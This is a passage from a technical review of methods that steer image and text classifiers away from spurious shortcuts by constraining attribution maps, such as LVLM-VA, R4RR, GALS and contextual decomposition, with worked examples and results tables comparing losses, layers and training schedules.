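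Agreement with the Critic's reasoning is weaker evidence than agreement about the clusters, because a well-written argument can make a wrong verdict look right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this effect in 14 models that judged whether answers to questions about pictures were correct. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but 29.7% of the same answers when they came with a plain justification. Recognising a letter on a radiograph is easier than answering most of these questions, but LVLM-VA's Judge works from the Critic's text, so it has little chance of noticing if the Critic misread the image. A second model that checked the image would probably do better without reading the Critic's reasons first.

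### A missed shortcut and a mismatched penalty

LVLM-VA depends on two kinds of attribution map. A Shapley-based map has to reveal the shortcut, and an input gradient has to measure the classifier's reliance on the shortcut well enough for the penalty to remove that reliance.

A map can miss a shortcut that the network uses. Friedrich and colleagues show a Grad-CAM map that does not highlight the grey patch in Decoy MNIST, although the network's test accuracy makes its reliance on the patch plain. Shapley values have blind spots of their own. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution of input *i* as

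$$
\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]).
$$

A pixel with a weight of 5 and an average brightness of 0.3 therefore gets no attribution in any image where its brightness is 0.3. But raising its brightness to 1 would change the score by 3.5.

A shortcut that receives no attribution doesn't get its own cluster. Every pixel belongs to some cluster, so the shortcut ends up in a neighbouring one, and whether it gets masked depends on what else that cluster contains. On the skin images, the mask would probably still cover it, because the Judge rejects everything except the lesion. On the knee images, the Judge would accept a tag that shares a cluster with a large part of the joint.

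The absence of a tag is even harder to judge. Because tags are rare on arthritic knees, an empty corner is evidence of arthritis. A Shapley map may highlight that corner, but the Critic will find no tag there to reject. The penalty then doesn't change how the network responds to that corner on images of arthritic knees, where the network needs to stop reacting to a tag. This may be one reason so many arthritic knees with tags remained misclassified.

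Even when the map reveals the tag, the penalty may have nothing to penalize. LVLM-VA's map is based on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, partly because gradients vanish when a signal saturates. Their example is a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. Suppose one input is the tag, the other is a healthy-looking joint, and the output is the evidence for "healthy". The table compares the gradient with DeepLIFT's attribution, measured from a reference image in which both inputs are 0.

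| Tag | Healthy-looking joint | Output | Gradient for the tag | DeepLIFT attribution to the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

In the top row, the Critic would reject the highlighted tag, but the gradient is already zero, so the penalty would change nothing. In the bottom row, the tag alone makes an arthritic knee look healthy. (The gradient has no single value in the last two rows because the output has just reached its limit.) The problem arises when a signal saturates inside the network. Selecting confident images does not necessarily cause it. In the logistic model of the 2017 penalty, the marked gradient grows with confidence, so the penalty works best on confident images.

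The two kinds of map often improve together. LVLM-VA's penalty on gradients also moved the Shapley-based attribution away from the patches in Decoy MNIST. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three kinds of map highlighted the patches before and after training with the gradient penalty. The score fell from 23.1% to zero for input gradients and from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM. For LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a picture, it fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. Test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without patches. The highlights that remained in the Grad-CAM and LIME maps therefore probably overstated the network's reliance on the patches.

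On skin lesions, however, the penalty produced better maps, halving the gradient score from 33.2% to 16.6%, but did not make the classifier more accurate.

Another approach is to measure how much the classifier relies on a feature before asking a vision-language model to judge it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this with DETECT, which uses an image generator whose internal controls each change something specific, such as a person's glasses, eyebrows or skin colour. DETECT adjusts one control at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes. When the effect is large, a vision-language model decides whether the feature is relevant to the task, and if it isn't, the feature counts as spurious. In a classifier for glasses, changes to features such as eyebrows or sunlight lowered the network's confidence and sometimes reversed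 its answer.

DETECT gives the vision-language model an observed change in output to judge instead of a heat map, and it can separate features that share the same pixels. It requires a generator trained on the same kind of image, and one control may change several features. It also uses gradients or similar measures to decide which controls to try, so it can still overlook a shortcut. Chen and colleagues use DETECT to test classifiers. Using its findings in training would require a penalty that does not rely on masks, because a control such as skin colour does not correspond to a mask.

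## Which explanation to constrain

LVLM-VA finds a shortcut with a Shapley-based map and then penalises an input gradient, and the two can give different attributions. The third premise, that the attribution map tracks what the model relies on, may therefore hold for one kind of explanation and fail for another. Researchers have also constrained class activation maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, contextual decomposition, influence functions and attention weights, and a value of zero means something different in each.

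### What each cell of a class activation map sees

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the strength of visual pattern *k* at cell (*i*, *j*) of the network's last grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that class *c* gives this pattern. The class activation map $M^c$ and the class score $s_c$ are

$$
M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij},\qquad s_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij},
$$

where *Z* is the number of cells and the score leaves out a constant. A zero means that the cell adds nothing to the class score. The pixels underneath the cell can still matter, because each cell reads a larger area of the picture than it covers on the map.

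A very small network shows the problem. Its pictures have three positions in a row. The value $b_t$ is 1 if position *t* shows a bird, $w_t$ is 1 if it shows water, and both are 0 for land. Each cell of the late layer reads its own position and the two beside it:

$$
A_t=\max(0,\;2b_t+w_{t-1}+w_{t+1}-2).
$$

The score for "waterbird" is the sum of the three cells, so the cells themselves are the class activation map.

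| Picture | Class activation map | Score for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Water, bird, water | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| Water, bird, land | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Land, bird, land | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Water, water, water | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The map never highlights the water, yet replacing the water with land lowers the score from 2 to 0. A penalty on what the map highlights outside the bird would be zero for every picture in the table. In the top row, an input gradient would reveal that the score depends on the water, because the score changes by 1 for each unit of water on either side.

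In a ResNet-50, a cell in a late layer can depend on a whole 224 by 224 picture. The pixels near the cell's position usually influence it most, so the map is often informative in an ordinary network. But a penalty encourages the network to move background information into the cells on the bird.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) penalises Grad-CAM, the gradient-weighted version of this map, and argues that many input-gradient methods act like edge detectors whose maps ignore what the network has learned. The 2018 randomisation test supports this for Guided Backprop, but plain input gradients and Grad-CAM both passed, so it gives no reason to prefer Grad-CAM to the gradients that Ross and colleagues penalise. The map in the three-position example would also pass, because it depends entirely on the network's weights.

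### Dividing the score among the inputs

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer. The basic rule, as set out by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is

$$
R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.
$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit *i* in the previous layer contributes to unit *j*. In the top row of the table, the bird contributes 2 to the middle cell and the water on each side contributes 1. The rule therefore divides the score of 2 into 1 for the bird and 0.5 for each patch of water. Half of the relevance falls on the background, which the class activation map left blank.

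The relevances in each layer add up to the class score, a property called conservation. Elisha and colleagues cite it as a reason to constrain relevance in CFT, because it makes the map a "faithful redistribution of the prediction signal". But conservation fixes only the total. The class activation map in the example also adds up to the class score, even though it doesn't highlight the water.

A pixel can have zero relevance because it contributes nothing, because its positive and negative contributions cancel, or because it is black. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that, in networks with standard ReLU units (which turn negative values into zero) and no constant terms, one common version of the rule gives each input a relevance equal to its gradient multiplied by its value. A black pixel has a value of 0, so it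 gets no relevance, however much the output would change if the pixel were lit. On Decoy MNIST, the patch that accompanies a 9 has a brightness of 30 out of 255. With the same gradient, it would get less than an eighth of the relevance of the white patch that accompanies a 0.

Relevance can still be a better guide than the gradient alone. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 wrong answers from language models, masking the highest-scoring pieces of the input until the model's top answer changes. Two versions of relevance propagation, including AttnLRP, which CFT uses, succeeded in all 60 cases, typically after masking about two pieces. Plain gradients failed in some cases. The models in this test had not been trained to produce particular maps.

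*Contextual decomposition*, which Rieger and colleagues penalise in a method called CDEP, starts from a marked region. It splits every number inside the network into a part that comes from the region and a part that comes from everything else, and carries both forward to the class score:

$$
s(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x).
$$

The penalty pushes the region's part, $\beta$, towards zero for regions that should not matter, but some quantities belong to neither part. In the three-position network, the bird and the water each contribute 2 to the middle cell, which then subtracts 2. Subtracting this 2 from the bird's part gives the water the entire score. Splitting it equally gives each of them 1. Subtracting it from the water's part leaves the water with zero, even though removing the water would eliminate the score. Every implementation needs a rule for assigning such quantities, and a zero means only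 that the region contributes nothing under that rule.

### Influence functions and the cost of each penalty

*Influence functions* concern training instead of a single prediction. They estimate how the learned weights would change if someone slightly altered a training example. Right for the Better Reasons (RBR) uses a simplified version, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as a derivative of the training loss *L* with respect to both the weights θ and an input value $x_d$:

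$$
I_d=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).
$$

RBR multiplies this influence by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product wherever the mask marks a pixel as irrelevant. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero, so RBR misses any reliance that the input gradient misses. It also has little effect on pictures that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, because their loss is nearly flat and altering them would hardly change the weights. The shortcut may work best on these pictures.

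Training can differentiate all of these quantities, but the cost varies.

| Quantity | What a zero means | What the penalty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A tiny change to the pixel does not change the output | Second derivatives through the whole network |
| Class activation map | The cell adds nothing to the class score | First derivatives |
| Grad-CAM | The cell's weighted sum is zero or negative | Second derivatives through the layers after the grid |
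| Relevance propagation | The pixel contributes nothing, its contributions cancel, or it is black | Differentiating through a full backward pass |
| Contextual decomposition | The region contributes nothing under the splitting rule | First derivatives, with two parts to carry through the network |
| Influence times gradient | Either factor is zero | Third derivatives |
| Attention weight | The word's own vector is left out of an average | First derivatives |

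In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments on Decoy MNIST, ordinary training took 96 seconds. Training took 291 seconds with a Grad-CAM penalty, 451 with contextual decomposition, 492 with input gradients and 1,009 with influence functions. Contextual decomposition needed the most graphics memory, although it avoids second derivatives.

### The dispute over attention weights

The text classifiers at the centre of this dispute first turn each word into a vector $h_t$. They then predict from the average of these vectors under the attention weights $\alpha_t$, which add up to 1:

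$$
h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t.
$$

If $\alpha_t$ is zero, the vector $h_t$ has no effect on this average. The word itself can still affect it, because most of these classifiers read the whole text before producing the vectors, so the vectors for neighbouring words may contain information about that word. Similarly, a cell in a late layer of an image classifier may contain information about neighbouring parts of the image.

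The strongest argument in *Attention is not Explanation* is based on this mixing. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of film reviews by attention and by input gradient, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The agreement averaged 0.37 when the classifier read the whole review first, and about 0.65 when it processed each word separately. They also showed that different attention weights can give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacement weights highlighted "was".

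Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the replacement weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after disconnecting the part of the network that computes them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had without changing the predictions.

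Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (which combines missed and false positives, with 1 as perfect) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

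For a training penalty, it matters more that models with near-identical predictions can have very different attribution maps, because training can lower the penalty by moving from one such model to another. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a 2020 method that does this deliberately. It trains models to give little attention to certain "impermissible" words while they demonstrably still rely on those words.

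In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. From experiments with people, they still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation. However, they measured attention's effect on people's trust and reliance, so their result is only weak evidence about whether attention weights describe the model correctly.

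### Do the maps reveal planted shortcuts?

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared maps with a direct measurement of reliance. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To measure reliance, they added the same feature to new pictures of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They considered a network to rely on the feature if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and to be normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every planted feature.

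They then gave pictures with a tag to both kinds of network and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical.

| Task | Input gradient, network relies on tag | Input gradient, normal network | Guided Backprop, network relies on tag | Guided Backprop, normal network |
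|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dogs, the normal network's input gradients resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than those of the network that relied on the tag. Guided Backprop separated the two networks better on every task, although it fails the randomisation test. Passing that test evidently doesn't predict well whether a map can reveal a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

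These results are worrying for a penalty, but they don't transfer to it exactly. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut needs the explanation map to reveal it, whereas a guidance map already marks the background. For the penalty to work, the explanation map's values in the background must fall when the model relies on the background less. Structural similarity mostly compares the patterns in two maps, while the penalty acts on the size of the values.

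Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the picture, whether or not participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that someone has named. Knowing what to look for helped these participants, as it helped text-guided training.

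### Six correction methods on the same shortcuts

Friedrich and colleagues compared four penalties with two other ways of using masks. One, called HINT, rewards the model when its Grad-CAM map highlights the object, instead of penalising it when the map highlights the shortcut. The other adds copies of the training pictures in which random values replace the shortcut, and doesn't constrain a map. They tested the methods on Decoy MNIST, a version of it with pictures of clothing, and skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on pictures where the shortcut is random or absent. The last column gives the change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, when the masks marked an arbitrary region that contained neither the digit nor the patch.

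| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions | Change with arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty (RBR) | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | −22.1 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | +17.8 |
| Grad-CAM reward (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | +4.1 |
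| Altered copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | +0.3 |

Networks trained on clothing without the grey patches reached 89.1%, so the input-gradient penalty removed essentially all of the damage. The Grad-CAM penalty removed about two thirds of it, perhaps partly because its grid is coarse. If the network's pooling layers halve the grid, as is usual, each cell of its last convolutional layer depends on 14 by 14 pixels. Four cells then depend on pixels in a corner patch, but only one of them lies mainly over the patch when software enlarges the map. The other three can carry information about the patch while adding little to the penalty.

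With contextual decomposition, correct masks raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 18.2 points and arbitrary masks raised it by 17.8, so almost none of the gain depended on marking the shortcut. With influence functions, arbitrary masks made some runs collapse, and the results varied by about 40 points.

On skin lesions, no method improved accuracy, but the Grad-CAM penalty cut the share of the patch area that Grad-CAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues also tested the networks on a set where the benign lesions had patches. Accuracy was higher on this set than on the one without patches, by 4.6 points before correction and 3.9 points afterwards. They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. Benign lesions with patches might also be easier to classify for other reasons, but a near-zero share is not enough to show that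 the networks have stopped relying on the patches.

The altered copies did about as well as the best penalties on both decoy datasets, but they depend more on complete masks. When the mask covered only half of the patch, they raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 6.7 points instead of 20.0, because the copies still contained the other half.

### A 2026 comparison without pixel masks

Delzer and Bender compared five newer or more widely used correction methods, none of which Friedrich and colleagues had tested. One of them, RR-ClArC, is a close relative of the input-gradient penalty. It uses pictures with and without the shortcut to find a direction *v* in the network's internal activations *a* that represents the shortcut. It then penalises the output *f* for changing along that direction:

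$$
L_{\text{RR}}=\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2.
$$

This method can separate features that share the same pixels, such as hair colour and gender in a photograph of a face. A zero derivative along *v* means that a tiny step in that direction leaves the output unchanged. The method needs pictures labelled for the shortcut instead of a mask. It fails if *v* misses part of the shortcut or includes part of the intended feature.

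Another of the five, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the picture's true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier has responded to the wrong feature, and the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

Most of the datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the versions shown in the table, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of these pictures, except in the ovarian follicle dataset, where Delzer and Bender kept the natural imbalance. The table gives the accuracy for each group in per cent.

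| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest per-group accuracy in six of the nine experiments. Neither method helped on another version of the cancer task, in which the shortcut was uneven in only one class. In most experiments, the rare combinations of class and shortcut had only two validation pictures each, so the choice of settings was unreliable.

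CFKD's success suggests that changing a feature and observing the output can work better than constraining an estimate of the feature's importance. But CFKD used a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert, and this teacher supplied knowledge of the intended task that RR-ClArC did not receive.

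## How the penalty is written and when it is applied

Two methods can constrain the same kind of explanation and still train a classifier differently, because their penalties may cover different errors or start at different times. One loss may penalise only the evidence that an explanation map shows on the water, while another also penalises any part of the bird that the map leaves blank. In Yang's experiments with R4RR, starting the penalty at a different time changed worst-group accuracy on the 100% version of Waterbirds by 40 points.

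### One small map under different losses

Suppose a picture has four cells. The bird's head is at the top left, its body is at the top right, and the two lower cells show water. Let $A$ be the classifier's attribution map, scaled so that its highest value is 1, and $M$ the guidance mask:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The 2017 penalty and GALS add up only what lies outside the mask, as squares (L2) or as absolute values (L1). With *c* running over the cells, this gives

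$$
L_{\text{sq}}=\sum_c(1-M_c)A_c^2=0.16,\qquad L_{\text{abs}}=\sum_c(1-M_c)\,|A_c|=0.40.
$$

The *energy loss* is the share of the evidence that falls outside the mask:

$$
L_{\text{energy}}=1-\frac{\sum_c M_cA_c}{\sum_c A_c}=1-\frac{1.2}{1.6}=0.25.
$$

An L1 distance to the mask compares the two in all *N* cells, including those on the bird:

$$
L_{\text{mask}}=\frac1N\sum_c|M_c-A_c|=\frac{0+0.8+0.4+0}{4}=0.30.
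$$

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much one distribution differs from another. Dividing each map by its total gives $P=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ for the guidance and $Q=(0.625,\,0.125,\,0.25,\,0)$ for the classifier, and

$$
\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.625}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.125}=0.58.
$$

The table compares this map with one that highlights only the head and one that highlights the whole bird evenly. It also includes per-pixel cross-entropy, which averages $-\log A_c$ over the cells inside the mask. CFT's reward for relevance inside the concepts has the same form.

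| Loss | Map $A$ | Head only | Whole bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the mask, squared | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the mask, absolute | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 distance to the mask | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 0.80 | infinite | 0 |
| KL, guidance map first | 0.58 | infinite | 0 |
| KL, classifier's map first | infinite | 0.69 | 0 |

A classifier that recognises the bird by its head has nothing to gain from spreading its evidence under the first three losses. The other four push it to use the body as well, whether or not the body helps to tell the classes apart. With the guidance map first, the divergence becomes infinite if any part of the bird is blank. With the classifier's map first, it becomes infinite if there is any evidence on the water. (In practice, software adds a small constant to keep the values finite.)

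The losses also differ in how a classifier can lower them without relying less on the water. Halving every attribution lowers the absolute sum outside the mask from 0.40 to 0.20, unless the software rescales the map first, but leaves the energy loss at 0.25. Doubling the evidence on the bird lowers the energy loss to 0.14, even though changing the water would still affect the output just as much.

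### Boxes, layers and a few annotations

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four of these losses on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC 2007 and COCO. The guidance came from hand-drawn boxes rather than text, and boxes were chosen because they take much less effort to draw than outlines. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of evidence inside the box, while the L1 distance gave the best trade-off between classification and the map's overlap with the box, so each did best on the measure closest to its own formula.

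A box around a bicycle also contains some street, so a loss that rewards the model for filling the box with evidence also rewards it for using the street. On pictures where the objects were outlined, Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss kept more of the evidence inside the box on the object itself. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss, but results with the L1 distance became steadily worse. With only 25 annotated pictures, 1% of the VOC training set, the share of evidence inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, and the F1 score fell by only 0.3. Annotating 10% of the pictures worked about as well as annotating all of them.

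They also varied the layer at which they computed the map. Constraining the map at the last layer improved the maps of every network they tried. Constraining it at the input worked much better for B-cos networks, whose design makes predictions easier to trace back to the pixels, than for ordinary networks, whose maps stayed noisy. Constraining a B-cos network at a middle layer improved its input-level map by a similar amount and made training 1.7 times as fast.

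For the 100% version of Waterbirds, Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes for 1% of the training pictures, or about 48. In their main results, the energy loss raised B-cos accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. They call this the worst group, but the full results in the supplement to *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* show that landbirds on water scored lower, rising only from 37.2% to 40.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved more, but only when the constraint was applied to its last layer. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on the same two groups, in which the bird and background don't match.

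| Layer and loss | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39.6 | 53.7 |
| Input, energy | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Input, L1 distance | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Last layer, energy | 56.1 | 60.7 |
| Last layer, L1 distance | 57.1 | 55.4 |

The choice of layer mattered more here than the choice of loss. The maps at the input were gradients multiplied by pixel values, and the same calculation at the last layer of a ResNet-50 gives nearly the same map as Grad-CAM.

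Faruqui and Dubey (2026) point out in *Learning from the Right Regions* that filling a box makes even less sense in medicine. A radiologist's box around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue, and a classifier should not need evidence from that tissue. Their loss for chest X-rays is a version of the energy loss that ignores values below half the maximum. On the four-cell map, it would keep only the head and give a loss of zero, although a quarter of the evidence is on the water.

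Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities, with penalty weights from 0 to 1. In EfficientNet-B1, one of the four, the share of evidence inside the boxes rose from 14.0% without the penalty to 55.3% at a weight of 0.1 and 62.5% at a weight of 1, while the F1 score barely changed, from 0.690 to 0.692. In the other three, F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.037 at a weight of 1. Each setting was trained only once. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so a classifier could stop using a shortcut without becoming more accurate. Still, the results show that a penalty can easily make a large change to a map while leaving the answers much the same.

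### From "Learning to Look" to R4RR

"Learning to Look" (Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the divergence to maps made from text. It compared the classifier's class activation map, as the first argument, with a WeCLIP+ map for the word "digit". It trained with this alignment loss alone for the first 11 of 30 epochs on ColoredMNIST and the first 13 on Decoy MNIST. (An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.) It then added the cross-entropy and raised λ after every epoch by a tenth of its starting value, to keep the emphasis on alignment.

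R4RR, from Yang's 2026 thesis, keeps the source of the maps but reverses both the direction of the divergence and the order of training. For each training picture, the loss takes four steps:

1. Compute the class activation map for the correct class, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. Call the result $a_c$.
2. Turn it into a distribution with a softmax, $Q_c=e^{a_c}/\sum_{c'}e^{a_{c'}}$.
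3. Shrink the guidance map to the same grid and divide it by its total to get $P_c$.
4. Add the divergence to the cross-entropy:

$$
L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}.
$$

The softmax makes this loss much gentler than the plain divergence. Because $a_c$ lies between 0 and 1, no cell's share of $Q$ can be more than *e* (about 2.7) times another's. If a bird fills 10 of the 49 cells and the guidance map is even over the bird, a classifier's map that matches it perfectly puts only 41% of $Q$ on the bird. The loss is then 0.89, its lowest possible value, compared with 1.59 for a flat $Q$.

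This version of the penalty still rewards covering the whole object, so R4RR does not only penalize looking at the background. On the four-cell map, the penalty starts at 0.57. Removing the evidence from the water lowers it to 0.49, but raising the evidence on the body to full strength, with the water unchanged, lowers it to 0.38.

Yang compared R4RR with a standard network and with GALS after tuning each method separately on Waterbirds and Red Meat. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

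| Test bed | Standard | GALS, re-tuned | R4RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% version | 71.2 | 76.0 | 87.1 |
| Waterbirds, 100% version | 40.3 | 57.2 | 84.8 |
| Decoy MNIST | 0.0 | 26.9 | 95.8 |
| Red Meat | 48.0 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

The gain over GALS is large everywhere except on Red Meat, where the difference of 3.9 points is close to R4RR's standard deviation of 3.4.

The figures for GALS are the best of four variants. Only one, the gradient penalty with maps from CLIP's transformer encoder, beat the standard network on either version of Waterbirds. With the original system's convolutional encoder, GALS reached 38.1% on the 100% version, compared with the 56.7% that Petryk and colleagues had reported. Yang tried 50 combinations of settings for each variant, so too little tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also far larger than the run-to-run variation in Petryk and colleagues'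 results, which suggests that GALS depends heavily on details of training.

### Classification first or alignment first

R4RR first trains with cross-entropy alone. It then resets the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and adds the alignment loss. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, it makes this switch after 73 of 200 epochs. Yang compared this schedule with two others, again by worst-group accuracy in per cent.

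| Schedule | Waterbirds, 95% version | Waterbirds, 100% version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment first | 67.6 | 44.6 |
| Both from the start | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification first | 87.1 | 84.8 |

On the 95% version, both alternatives did worse than a standard network with no alignment loss. Yang suggests that training on classification first gives the network a stable representation, which alignment can then steer away from the background, whereas in joint training the network may learn the shortcut before alignment can take effect. The second half of this explanation is puzzling, because 73 epochs of ordinary training give the network even more time to learn the shortcut.

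Research on correcting networks after training offers a more convincing account. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) builds on evidence that a standard network learns the intended features fairly well despite a shortcut, so retraining only its last layer can correct much of the problem. If so, Yang's network has already learned bird features after the first phase but gives too much weight to water. A class activation map is a sum of features multiplied by last-layer weights, so an alignment loss can shift that weight directly to features located on the bird. If alignment comes first, the network may have few useful bird features beyond those from its earlier training on ImageNet.

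The order may not account for the whole gain. On the 100% version, the learning rate also drops to about an eighth when alignment begins, so the second phase makes only gentle adjustments to a trained network. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* and Rao and colleagues also apply their penalties to networks that have already learned to classify. On Red Meat, however, the tuned schedule starts alignment after only two of 150 epochs, which is almost joint training, so learning to classify first is not a general rule, even for R4RR.

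The best λ varied just as much. It was 11 on Red Meat, 295 on the 95% version of Waterbirds and 496 on the 100% version, close to the search's upper limit of 500. The method was fairly stable around the chosen settings for the 100% version. Changing λ by a quarter, or the penalty's start by ten epochs, left worst-group accuracy between 82.5% and 85.1%.

Values of λ are hard to compare across losses because the losses have different scales. GALS used 10,000 for its sum of gradients, while Rao and colleagues used between 0.0005 and 0.005 for the energy loss on everyday photographs. The 2017 advice to make the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy doesn't apply to R4RR. When the bird covers ten cells and λ is 496, the alignment term can't fall below about 440, but most of that is a constant that doesn't affect training.

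### Separating the map from the loss

R4RR differs from GALS in its guidance maps, its loss and its schedule. Yang tested different map sources and found that the maps are not the main reason for R4RR's lead. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, the GALS loss reached 40.9% with R4RR's maps, while R4RR's loss and schedule reached 76.2% with GALS's original type of map.

This test changes both the loss and the schedule. The comparison of schedules helps separate their effects because one of its rows uses R4RR's loss with GALS's schedule, in which both terms are active from the start. With that schedule and the same maps, replacing the GALS loss with R4RR's raised worst-group accuracy from 40.9% to 63.4%. Delaying the alignment loss raised it further, to 84.8%. The loss and the delay thus contributed about 22 and 21 points, though standard deviations of 7 to 9 points make the split approximate.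 The comparison doesn't include a delayed gradient penalty, so it is unclear whether GALS's main problem was using the wrong loss or starting it too early.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for Yang's test with 15% of the guidance maps blurred or inverted.

| Test bed | Original maps | 15% blurred | 15% inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% version | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Waterbirds, 100% version | 84.8 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
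| Decoy MNIST | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Red Meat | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

None of the changes is larger than the variation between runs. Inverting some of the maps has a mild effect because R4RR scales each map to sum to 1. For a bird on 10 of 49 cells, a correct map assigns 0.1 to each bird cell, while an inverted map assigns about 0.026 to each of the 39 background cells. Averaged over 85% correct and 15% inverted maps, a bird cell still gets 0.085 and a background cell 0.004. The test therefore shows that R4RR tolerates scattered mistakes, but it doesn't show that R4RR would tolerate a guide that consistently highlights water.

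### Higher accuracy with a worse map

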